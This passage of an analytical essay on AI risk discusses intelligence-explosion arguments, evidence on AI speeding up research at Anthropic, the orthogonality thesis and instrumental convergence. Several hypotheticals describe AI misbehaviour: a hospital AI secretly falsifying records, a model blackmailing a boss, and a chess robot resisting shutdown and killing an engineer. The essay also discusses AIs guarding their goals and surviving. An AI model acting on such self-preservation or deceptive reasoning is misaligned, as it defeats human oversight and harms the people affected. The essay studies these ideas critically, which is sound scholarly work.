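Other critics hold that intelligence depends on having a body and dealing with an environment. If an AI without these can never match a person, the equivalence premise is false. Chalmers discusses a related argument from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who denied that the brain works by applying rules to symbols. Dreyfus allowed that the brain might be another kind of mechanical system, and Chalmers points out that engineers could build that kind too. Today's neural networks are an example. The argument for an intelligence explosion is also compatible with giving an AI a robot body or better instruments. If a mind's intelligence depends partly on its surroundings, improving them is another way to improve the mind.

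A second version accepts all three premises but disputes the words "soon after". Luuk (2026) argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that a cell culture or a materials test takes as long however clever the experimenter is. In his simulations, an agent searches for useful discoveries by testing hypotheses one at a time. Even an agent that always chose the best available hypothesis needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, compared with 9.4 when each test was a hundred times faster.

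Luuk also derives a limit on how much intelligence can speed up discovery. If one agent picks the best hypothesis 90% of the time and another does so 10% of the time, and both otherwise guess at random, the first can make discoveries at most nine times as fast. He assumes that intelligence affects only the choice of what to test next, but a real superintelligence might also invent a quicker test or learn more from each result. Luuk accepts that the bottleneck is weaker in purely digital fields. Much of AI research is digital, so his objection applies more to what an AI could do in the physical world after an intelligence explosion than to the explosion itself.

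The amplification premise does not require infinite intelligence, so physical limits would defeat it only if they lay close to human ability. Yudkowsky argues that they do not, because neurons fire at most a couple of hundred times a second and their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. Chalmers adds that it would be surprising if evolution had stopped near the maximum. A stronger objection, from Thorstad, is that physical constraints begin to slow progress long before the ultimate limit. Transistors are already only about ten atoms wide, and chip factories cost billions of dollars.

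### Why logic does not settle the matter

Chalmers's conclusion follows if his premises are true, and the remaining dispute is mostly about one of them. We can't work out from a definition of intelligence whether the tenth improvement will be harder than the first, or whether AI systems that are better at research will outpace the difficulty. To find out whether the loop of self-improvement explodes, continues or fades, people have to measure how much research each improvement takes and how much of that research AI can do. The wider debate follows a similar pattern. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to compare the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, and found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk differed mainly in their forecasts and in their beliefs about what causes what.

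## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Growth economists have a simple model that relates the difficulty of each improvement to the amount of research AI can do. Some measurements from inside a leading AI company have also been public since November 2026, although most of the evidence behind them is secret.

### A model of the loop

Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, so that when *A* doubles, the same chips accomplish twice as much. Let *L* be the amount of research labour. In the model, the growth rate of *A* is

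(d*A*/d*t*) / *A* = *k* · *L*ᵃ · *A*⁻ᵇ,

where *k* is a constant. The exponent *a* measures how much extra labour helps. If it is 1, twice the labour makes progress twice as fast, and it is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent *b* measures how quickly the remaining improvements get harder to find, which was Thorstad's point about the fishing pond.

While people do the research, *L* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does the research, more efficient software lets the same chips do more research, so *L* is proportional to *A* and the growth rate is proportional to *A*ᵃ⁻ᵇ. Progress accelerates if *a* is larger than *b*, usually written as *r* = *a*/*b* > 1. In steady growth, *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research labour.

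Suppose *a* is 1 and the first doubling takes six months.

| *r* | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 3.1 years |
| 1 | The same | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 27 years |

At *r* = 0.7, each doubling takes longer than the last, but software still becomes 64 times as efficient in about seven years. That might be enough if AI is already close to human ability when the feedback loop starts. Values of *r* just above and below 1 are hard to tell apart early on, because the second doubling takes 5.6 months if *r* is 1.1 and 6.5 months if it is 0.9. If *r* is above 1, efficiency in the equation becomes infinite at a finite date, but only because the equation ignores Ord's generation time.

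### Chips, training runs and the work people still do

The model also leaves out experiments. A researcher with a new training method has to try it, and that takes chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

labour⁰·⁵⁵ × compute⁰·⁴⁵,

where "compute" means the computing power available for research. If a company doubles both, progress doubles. If it doubles only the labour, progress rises by a factor of 2⁰·⁵⁵, or about 1.46.

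This makes a software-only explosion much harder. With a fixed stock of chips, the formula in effect multiplies *r* by 0.55. A loop with an *r* of 1.2 when chips grow along with labour has an *r* of only 0.66 if the stock is fixed, so it fades. To accelerate on software alone, a loop would need an *r* above about 1.8 before this reduction.

Even this formula may overstate the speedup, because it allows labour to replace chips without limit. By this formula, a millionfold increase in labour would speed up progress about 2,000-fold on the same machines, but it's hard to see what useful work most of those researchers could do. Training a leading model also takes about three months, which limits the speed of progress because the laboratory can't learn everything it needs from smaller runs.

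Tasks that only people can do also limit the speed-up. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) call them "weak links", because output depends heavily on the slowest necessary task, however fast the others become. If people still do a tenth of the work, research can speed up at most tenfold, as in Thorstad's example.

The reply is that the human share of the work need not stay at a tenth. If automation cuts it to 5%, the limit rises to 20 times the old speed, and at 2.5% it rises to 40. Halving the human share every six months would double the limit just as often, so the remaining human tasks would slow the feedback loop without stopping it. This argument fails if the last tasks are much harder to automate than the first. Those tasks might include choosing which experiments are worth running and anything that requires another person's permission.

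### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, invited it to do the assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks on it between August and October, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment for the work.

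METR's main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's comparison that the company made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the two years before.

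The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in the result because, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. If METR changes its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. When models from all developers are included, the estimate is 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

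Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times.

METR also confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. One researcher plausibly explained that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI's help they now try far more of them. But another employee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

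Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR writes that it redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic says this was because the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify.

The strength of this evidence therefore depends partly on how far METR's judgement can be trusted. METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its own conclusion about automated research, and that a summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a "no". However, one member of the autumn team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, though a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledges that it could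 lose future access if it criticises redactions. I would give METR's estimate more weight than the public data alone would justify, but I would not treat 80% as a measurement.

Anthropic's figures were close to METR's. Brinsa describes an August report in which Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version, Anthropic called it plausible that the overall speedup was already more than twofold, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of that version's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

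### From doubled progress to tenfold researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) calculates how much faster in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

The growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of training compute and software efficiency. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. Training compute is still growing at its old rate, so if the total doubles to four, software has to contribute three units, three times as much as before. If software had originally contributed two-thirds of the growth, it would have to speed up 2.5 times. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration.

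Researchers need compute to test their ideas for improving software. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so that progress is proportional to the square root of each. Speeding up software progress 2 to 3 times with the same chips would then require 4 to 9 times as much labour (2² to 3²).

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. The human workforce is growing at about its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising to hold progress at the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months of this, the necessary speed-up is about tenfold, but stresses that it could be substantially more or less.

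A tenfold speed-up would be like putting researchers in what Cotra calls a "time warp bubble", where they live through ten days for every day outside. This differs from having ten times as many employees, who would get in each other's way. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this kind of speed-up serial labour acceleration. At 4x, a company would be indifferent between having its AI systems and having every employee do everything, including meetings, four times as fast. In April 2026, Redwood Research thought even 4x at Anthropic was very unlikely.

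The arithmetic is sound, but it magnifies any error in the starting figure. Suppose software and training compute used to contribute equally. Without the last step, overall progress that is 1.4 times as fast, METR's figure with all developers' models, requires software progress to be 1.8 times as fast, which implies a labour speed-up of 1.8², or about 3.2. Across the range of overall speed-ups that would not have surprised METR, from 1.3 to 3, the implied labour speed-up ranges from about 2.6 to 25.

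Cotra notes that the tenfold figure fits well with what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji, staff estimated that the best internal model sped them up about 12 times on average. METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

More careful estimates are mostly lower, though they are for earlier dates. Respondents to a survey that METR (2026) published in May thought AI had made their work a median of 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and had made them 3 times as fast. They put the value multiplier at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected it to reach 2.5 by March 2027. If Cotra's tenfold figure is right for Anthropic, its researchers either gained far more than the respondents or made most of that gain within a few months.

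Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* shows that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, since more code isn't necessarily better code, or even useful. Kwa (2026) calculates that if the new code were as good and concise as the old, coding agents alone would have more than doubled researchers' speed, though not all of Kwa's colleagues at METR agree.

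METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) used a randomized experiment rather than self-reports. Participants were randomly assigned one of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and had eight hours to make the same script for fine-tuning a model run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This compares two AI models, so the speed-up over working without AI would presumably be larger. The result comes from a single pilot on a task with an unusually clear score.

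### Other explanations for the acceleration

METR ruled out training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but laboratories also use compute for experiments. Tadepalli argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers faster, the company would have had a strong incentive to buy more chips for them, because their ideas would otherwise have had to wait for compute. Counting that extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

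Greenblatt's exponents show roughly why. If labour and experiment compute rise in proportion, labour accounts for 55% of the extra progress (measured in logarithms), and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. Tadepalli argues from what a sensible company would do, not from a record of what Anthropic bought. But if he is right, much of the feedback depends on getting more chips, and the loop is weaker on software alone than the headline figure suggests. The labour speed-up in Cotra's calculation would also be smaller, because the calculation assumes that experiment compute did not speed up.

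In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running series of comments, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests instead that Anthropic may have gotten the same benefit from reinforcement learning that OpenAI got a year earlier. When OpenAI began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length in 2024, its progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in speed. Nobody credited coding agents with that, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up in 2024, but it doubled in speed in late 2025. If AI assistance had added a second doubling to the first, the leading models should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, and they are not.

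This explains the timing of Anthropic's jump rather well, and it fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. It is less clear why the gain from a new training method would persist through October 2026, when METR thinks AI had become the main cause. METR's reasons for this view are redacted. Anthropic's progress should continue at about the new rate or slow down if it changed its method once, but speed up again in 2027 if AI is doing more and more of the research.

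### Benchmarks and real research

All the figures for Anthropic's progress come from well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Research also involves deciding which questions are worth asking and noticing when a result is suspiciously good. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google about how their staff use AI. It uses the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. The task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those seen in practice at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. OpenAI's real figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

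Writing a finished research paper is an even harder test. In "shadow evaluations" in August 2026, authors rejected the papers that AI systems had written. This is good evidence that AI could not replace those researchers at the time. It is weaker evidence about whether AI helps them, because a system that writes a bad paper on its own may still run the experiments for a researcher's paper in an afternoon.

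The same distinction matters for the claim, still current in December 2025, that no AI system had sustained its own improvement. METR's account a year later does not contradict that claim. Chan and Huamani report METR's finding that AI could not yet make major contributions entirely on its own to the most important steps of training, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". Progress seems to have accelerated anyway, with people still in charge of those steps. In its May review, METR had criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could automate all of it.

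### What forecasters concluded

METR's result surprised people who follow the subject closely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), where "RSI" means recursive self-improvement, reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its intelligence explosion scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecast dates within five days.

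In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give the group's new forecasts beside the old ones. They define a superhuman AI researcher as AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In November all the forecasters thought one was likely to arrive during 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

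The group takes METR's estimates to mean that AI alone has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level, which is about what four-fifths of a 0.9 increase gives. In August even its most aggressive model had put the chance of that by November below 4%. The forecasters then used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
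| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only the runs that reach a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The forecasts agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. They rely on METR's estimate, Anthropic's figures or the impressions of Anthropic employees, so a mistake about one company could move several of them. The full model's date also moves later if the model has to match one more data point, a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May. A group that changes its forecast by a year or more because of a single report, even a good one, had little data before.

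Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that are easy to run together. One is that AI will soon automate AI research, which Tom Davidson now thinks much more likely. The other is that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence, even with a fixed stock of chips. For this he has made only a moderate update. His reasoning follows the loop round:

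- A better model supplies more research labour. This link looks much stronger than Davidson had thought, since a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in labour.
- More labour produces more research. Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace without running short of compute, which rules out the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks. It doesn't rule out a shortage later, and Davidson always found that version more plausible.
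- More research produces a better model. Some of the recent progress came because improvements were easier to find than before, for example in reinforcement learning, so this link looks a little stronger too.

In his view, an intelligence explosion remains "far from inevitable". Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks as well.

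AI could also become superhuman at AI research without being superintelligent. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that the AI Futures Project treats superintelligence as simply the next milestone after superhuman AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time often think the delay will come from outside the laboratory, because AI needs data from medicine, management or engineering that nobody can generate by writing better code. METR's measurements don't bear on this, so someone who thought in October that AI would become superb at AI research and then stall has no reason to change their mind. But to prevent the risk, the stall would have to come before AI acquires the skills that confer power, and on Carlsmith's lower threshold a few of those skills might be enough.

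Researchers already disagreed about this stage before METR's findings. In August and September 2025, Severin Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from leading laboratories and universities. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They mostly agreed that AI would go from assisting with research to doing it, but disagreed about what would happen next. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the laboratory researchers, who have seen more of the evidence. But the laboratory researchers also work in the field where AI helps most, and may overestimate how well it will do elsewhere.

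The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, found a similar problem at an expert workshop in 2025. Participants' expectations rested on such different assumptions that new data might not settle who was right. METR's figures partly support this. They are hard to reconcile with the view that AI barely helps, but they are consistent with both an imminent intelligence explosion and a feedback loop that a shortage of chips will soon limit.

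Seventeen of the 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to keep more and more of their best research systems for internal use. Keeping models internal already affects what outsiders can see. Mowshowitz points out that the scores of the released Claude models alone could reflect a one-time jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace. A sustained acceleration looks more likely than a one-time jump only when the scores of unreleased models are included, which METR could do because Anthropic let it.

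## Whether greater intelligence would bring good goals

A superintelligence that wanted what was best for people would be much less frightening, however fast it arrived. According to the orthogonality thesis, we can't rely on greater intelligence to bring such goals. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". Many people expect otherwise, because they think a mind that understood everything else better than we do ought to understand right and wrong better too.

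A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph on which nearly every point is a possible agent. There are a few exceptions, such as a very simple system that might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, or an intelligent agent that strongly wanted to be stupid and might not stay intelligent for long.

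### Possible, likely, or a result of today's training

People use the thesis to support three claims of very different strength:

- *Possible.* A superintelligence with terrible goals could exist. Bostrom's thesis goes no further than this, and he adds in a footnote that giving an AI some particular goal might still be hard in practice.
- *Likely.* There is a substantial chance that a superintelligence people actually build would have such goals.
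- *A result of today's training.* The methods that developers now use would produce such goals if they led to superintelligence.

The argument for existential risk requires that a superintelligence be likely to have bad goals. Showing that bad goals are possible refutes the claim that a superintelligence is bound to be good, but it doesn't show that bad goals are likely. Evidence about how AI is trained today would help to show that, provided superintelligence comes from today's methods.

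*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an EA Forum post, criticizes people for moving from the possibility claim to a much more extreme one. On this reading, you can't infer anything about an AI's goals from its intelligence, and because so few possible goals are compatible with human survival, a superintelligence is almost certain to be hostile. In one informal poll, 14 of 16 respondents took the orthogonality thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have little or no relationship. In another, with different wording, 10 of 13 chose the weaker reading. The case for risk doesn't need the extreme version, since even a one-in-ten chance of a hostile superintelligence would be alarming.

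### Hume and the space of possible minds

The oldest support for the thesis comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Believing there is a glass of water in front of you won't make you drink it unless you are thirsty. If Hume was right, a superintelligence could learn every fact, including facts about what is good, without gaining a new desire.

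Bostrom's thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs might motivate by themselves. An AI could have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs, or could become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring them. Bostrom also distinguishes intelligence from rationality in a fuller sense. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday, and who would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational, but the man could still be a brilliant planner, and his skill at planning determines how much he can affect the world.

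Another argument starts from how similar human minds are. Yudkowsky (2006, a draft of a book chapter published in 2008) explains why evolution made people so alike. Suppose a complicated trait requires ten genes, and half the population carries each one. Only one person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would have all ten. Evolution can therefore build complex machinery only from genes that nearly everyone has. As a result, people share nearly the same mental equipment, but an AI need not have any of it.

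People usually predict what another mind will do by imagining themselves in its place. This works well for other people but can fail for other kinds of minds. Yudkowsky's example is an old science-fiction magazine cover on which a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist assumed that the insect would share a man's tastes. The artist might reply that an advanced insect would notice how much nicer soft skin is and re-engineer itself to like it, but an insect that likes hard shells has no reason to want that change. People who hope that a very intelligent AI would come to see the value of human life may be making the same mistake.

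In a 2008 post, *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Yudkowsky considers all the minds whose design takes a trillion bits or less to specify, of which there are about two to the power of a trillion. Each of these minds is a chance for a claim about all of them to be false, or for a claim that at least one has some property to be true.

The wide range of possible minds is good support for the claim that a superintelligence could lack good goals, but it counts equally against the claims that every superintelligence will be hostile and that every one will be kind. Yudkowsky warns against both sorts of generalisation. We also can't derive a probability from the size of this range, because developers do not pick minds from it at random. Today's leading models are all neural networks trained on much the same human text, so they may form a fairly tight cluster within it.

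### The paperclip maximiser

The best-known illustration of the thesis is an AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom mentions it alongside an AI that counts the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, and one that calculates digits of pi forever. In the usual story, the paperclip AI becomes superintelligent and turns the world into paperclips. It turns people into paperclips too, because their bodies contain material it can use and not because it is hostile to them.

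The paperclip maximiser example is meant to show that a silly goal is compatible with great intelligence, and that an AI could destroy people without hating them. It is not a forecast that anyone will build such a machine. Nor does it require the AI to misunderstand its instructions. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) repeats a common objection to a similar story, that an AI which confused human happiness with the number of smiling faces would hardly be intelligent. But a paperclip maximiser could know that its makers only wanted some paperclips for the office, and it would still have no reason to care.

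Bostrom predicted that simple goals like these would be easier to build into an AI than human-like values. That was plausible for programs written by hand, but it looks doubtful for neural networks, whose goals come from training.

### Whether a superintelligence would discover what is right

If some things are right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks, a superintelligence might discover this, as it would discover new physics, and behave accordingly. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) says this requires that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that knowing them compels the agent to act on them. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and philosophers dispute every part of it.

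Even if a superintelligence followed the true morality, people would be safe only if that morality favoured keeping them alive. If it demanded as much pleasure as possible from every kilogram of matter, a superintelligence might have a duty to replace human brains with something more efficient. In 2014, Bostrom suggested a compromise in which nearly all of the accessible universe would go to producing pleasure and people would keep the Milky Way.

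If each of these four conditions had a 70% chance of holding, assuming the earlier ones held, the chance of all four holding would be 0.7⁴, or about 24%. That would lower the risk noticeably, but few people would accept the risk that remained.

The hardest condition to accept is that knowing what is right must lead to doing it, because knowing what is right seems so different from caring about it. A tobacco executive can know how many people cigarettes kill and still sell them. Bostrom adds that even if fully understanding moral truth did motivate everyone who understood it, an AI might be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty that understanding requires.

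Reflection might not change an AI's goals either. In Häggström's example, a paperclip maximiser wonders whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. To compare the two goals it needs a standard, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. By that standard, switching is nearly always a bad idea. (An exception would be a more powerful AI that threatened to destroy every paperclip unless the maximiser changed its goal.)

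The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a machine that intelligent could not rise above such a narrow standard. Häggström answered that if it did, paperclips had never been its final goal, only its goal until it found a worthier one. He admits that this is a little circular. It assumes that a very intelligent mind can have a fixed goal of this kind, which someone who believes in the Tall Order would deny.

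### Whether the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the argument switches between two senses of "intelligence". They say the claim that a superintelligence would escape human control assumes general intelligence, like ours but greater, while the claim that it could have any goal assumes only instrumental intelligence, the ability to reach whatever goal one has been given. General intelligence includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth having, so the second claim, known as orthogonality, seems false of it. A Go program has a lot of instrumental intelligence, but it isn't a threat because it has no information about anything beyond the board.

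To become dangerous, the Go program would have to start thinking about the wider world. It would have to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, or that killing everyone would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why a machine capable of these thoughts could not also think that it is better to keep a promise than to break it, or that some things matter more than Go.

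Häggström replies that no line is needed, because the machine can consider all of these thoughts. For example, it can consider the statement that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If "utility" means games of Go won, the statement is false, and an intelligent machine will reject it. If the statement means that the killing would leave the world with less pleasure and more suffering, the machine may well agree and still go ahead, because its goal is to win games of Go.

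This seems to me a good answer to the charge of equivocation. Skill at finding means to ends in a very wide range of situations is a single kind of intelligence. It could be enough to escape human control, and it is compatible with caring only about Go.

Müller and Cannon are more persuasive when they point out that people do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones. Häggström suggests that people do this because they have no clear idea of what they want, whereas a superintelligence would know what it wants. But a neural network might be as unclear about its goals as we are, and its goals could then change as it thought about them, for better or worse. Müller and Cannon acknowledge that they may be wrong, and that a highly capable AI with merely instrumental intelligence could still do very great damage.

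### Whether intelligence is inseparable from values

In August 2026 the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argued from biology that intelligence and values cannot be separated. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous, so its perception is already an evaluation, not a neutral record that it judges afterward. Heylighen thinks every real intelligence needs filters like this, because there are far too many possibilities to consider without them. For example, a chess game with 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns can go in 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, different ways. On his account, an AI that judged everything by its effect on paperclips would be overwhelmed by the possibilities long before it could threaten anyone.

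An intelligent system needs some way to ignore what doesn't matter, but what matters depends on its goal, and ignoring the rest doesn't require kindness. Chess programs beat the best human players by concentrating on promising lines of play, and they have no ethics. Heylighen also says that an AI could never eliminate every possible obstacle to its plans, from hurricanes to nesting birds. But companies build factories without listing every possible obstacle, and a paperclip maximiser could do the same.

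He writes that natural selection promotes selfishness and the urge to dominate rivals. So even if intelligence always comes with values, those values may be bad.

### Values learned from human text

Heylighen has a better argument about language models. They learn from documents written by people, who mostly condemn murder and approve of helping others. Given the words "Killing innocent people is", a model will probably continue with something like "morally wrong". If someone asks it to design the most productive paperclip factory possible, it will not propose human bodies as a raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to these models.

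A model trained on human text probably starts much closer to human values than a mind picked at random from Yudkowsky's enormous space of possible minds. This counts against the claim that today's training would produce utterly alien goals. It doesn't refute the possibility claim, since the thesis covers minds of every kind.

It is less clear how close training on human text brings a model's goals to human ethics. Heylighen assumes that the people who wrote the text follow conventional ethics, and thinks it highly unlikely that their documents include plans for crimes. But people have written a great deal of propaganda, fraud and fiction with convincing villains. To predict all of this, a model has to learn how cruel people reason as well as kind ones. Whether it acts like the cruel people or the kind ones depends partly on later training, which rewards results.

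Heylighen accepts some of these dangers. He says that users can get around a model's ethical training, and that a model trying to save someone's job might look for material to blackmail their boss unless its developers had trained it not to. He also warns that if AI agents could copy themselves and vary, selection might give them values that conflict with ours.

### An expert in ethics that behaves badly

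Suppose an AI advises a hospital's ethics committee and gives better opinions than any human member. The hospital then puts it in charge of the waiting list, where it secretly falsifies records to meet a target, a week after explaining clearly and correctly why doing so would be wrong.

Anyone who agrees with Kant that real moral insight brings the motivation to act on it has to say that the AI never truly knew this was wrong. But if the AI's advice remains excellent, even on cases unlike any it has seen before, denying that it knew is mostly a decision about how to use the word "know", and leaves the patients no better off.

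A follower of Hume would say that the AI knows what is right but doesn't care. Perhaps it cares a little, but the target matters more to it. Or its advice and conduct may come from different parts of its training, with no single set of values behind both. Whichever explanation is right, expert moral reasoning did not guarantee good behaviour, as we would expect from the orthogonality thesis. The example doesn't show how common such systems would be.

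Heylighen cites research suggesting that language models improve at moral reasoning as their general reasoning improves. That is encouraging, but the hospital's AI would also pass a test of moral reasoning. Better evidence would be that more capable models also behave better when they could gain by cheating and nobody seems to be checking, even if their developers had done nothing special to make them honest.

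### Between a guarantee and a forecast

Intelligence and good goals might still go together in practice. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* lists several ways this could happen. Nearly all developers want an AI that is compatible with human life, and such an AI might be no harder to build than any other kind. Or perhaps an AI cannot model social behaviour well without some real sense of social responsibility.

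Häggström describes a middle position that came from the researcher Stuart Armstrong. As an AI reflects on its goals and changes them, it might settle on one of a limited number of possible sets of goals, some good and some terrible. Developers would then have to make sure that the AI started with goals close to a good set. This position falls between the orthogonality thesis, which if right means the AI could settle on almost any goals, and the Moral Realism Tall Order, under which it would always settle on the same ones.

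The orthogonality thesis implies that intelligence alone would not guarantee that a superintelligence had good goals, but it does not predict that its goals would be bad. Whether they were would depend on how developers made it. The danger of a bad goal would depend on what the AI had reason to do in pursuing it. Even a goal that sounds harmless, such as making more paperclips, could be dangerous if it gave the AI a reason to acquire power.

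## Whether most goals lead to seeking power

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro originated the idea that very different goals would give an AI the same reasons to acquire power. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he predicted that sufficiently advanced AI of any design would have certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Such an AI would try to improve itself, protect its goals from change, protect itself from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently.

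Omohundro's usual example is a chess robot. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, says that the robot should try not to be turned off, because it plays no chess while it is off. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), on Omohundro's website, extends this reasoning. The robot compares possible futures by how much good chess it plays in them. It plays none if someone unplugs it, so it acquires the intermediate goal of preventing that. If it expects a particular engineer to keep trying, it has a reason to kill that engineer, and a goal that concerns only chess gives it no reason not to. The robot doesn't have to fear death or hate anyone, but, like Müller and Cannon's Go program, it would have to know about the world beyond the board.

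Bostrom disliked the word "drive", since nobody has a drive to file a tax return, even though filing one helps with almost any goal. His instrumental convergence thesis says that certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists five:

- Survival. An agent that still exists next year can work toward its goal next year. Software might not care about any particular copy of itself, as long as another copy carries on.
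- Keeping its goals. As with the paperclip maximiser, switching goals usually means achieving less of the present one. But an agent might deliberately adopt a new goal, such as keeping its promises, so that others will trust it.
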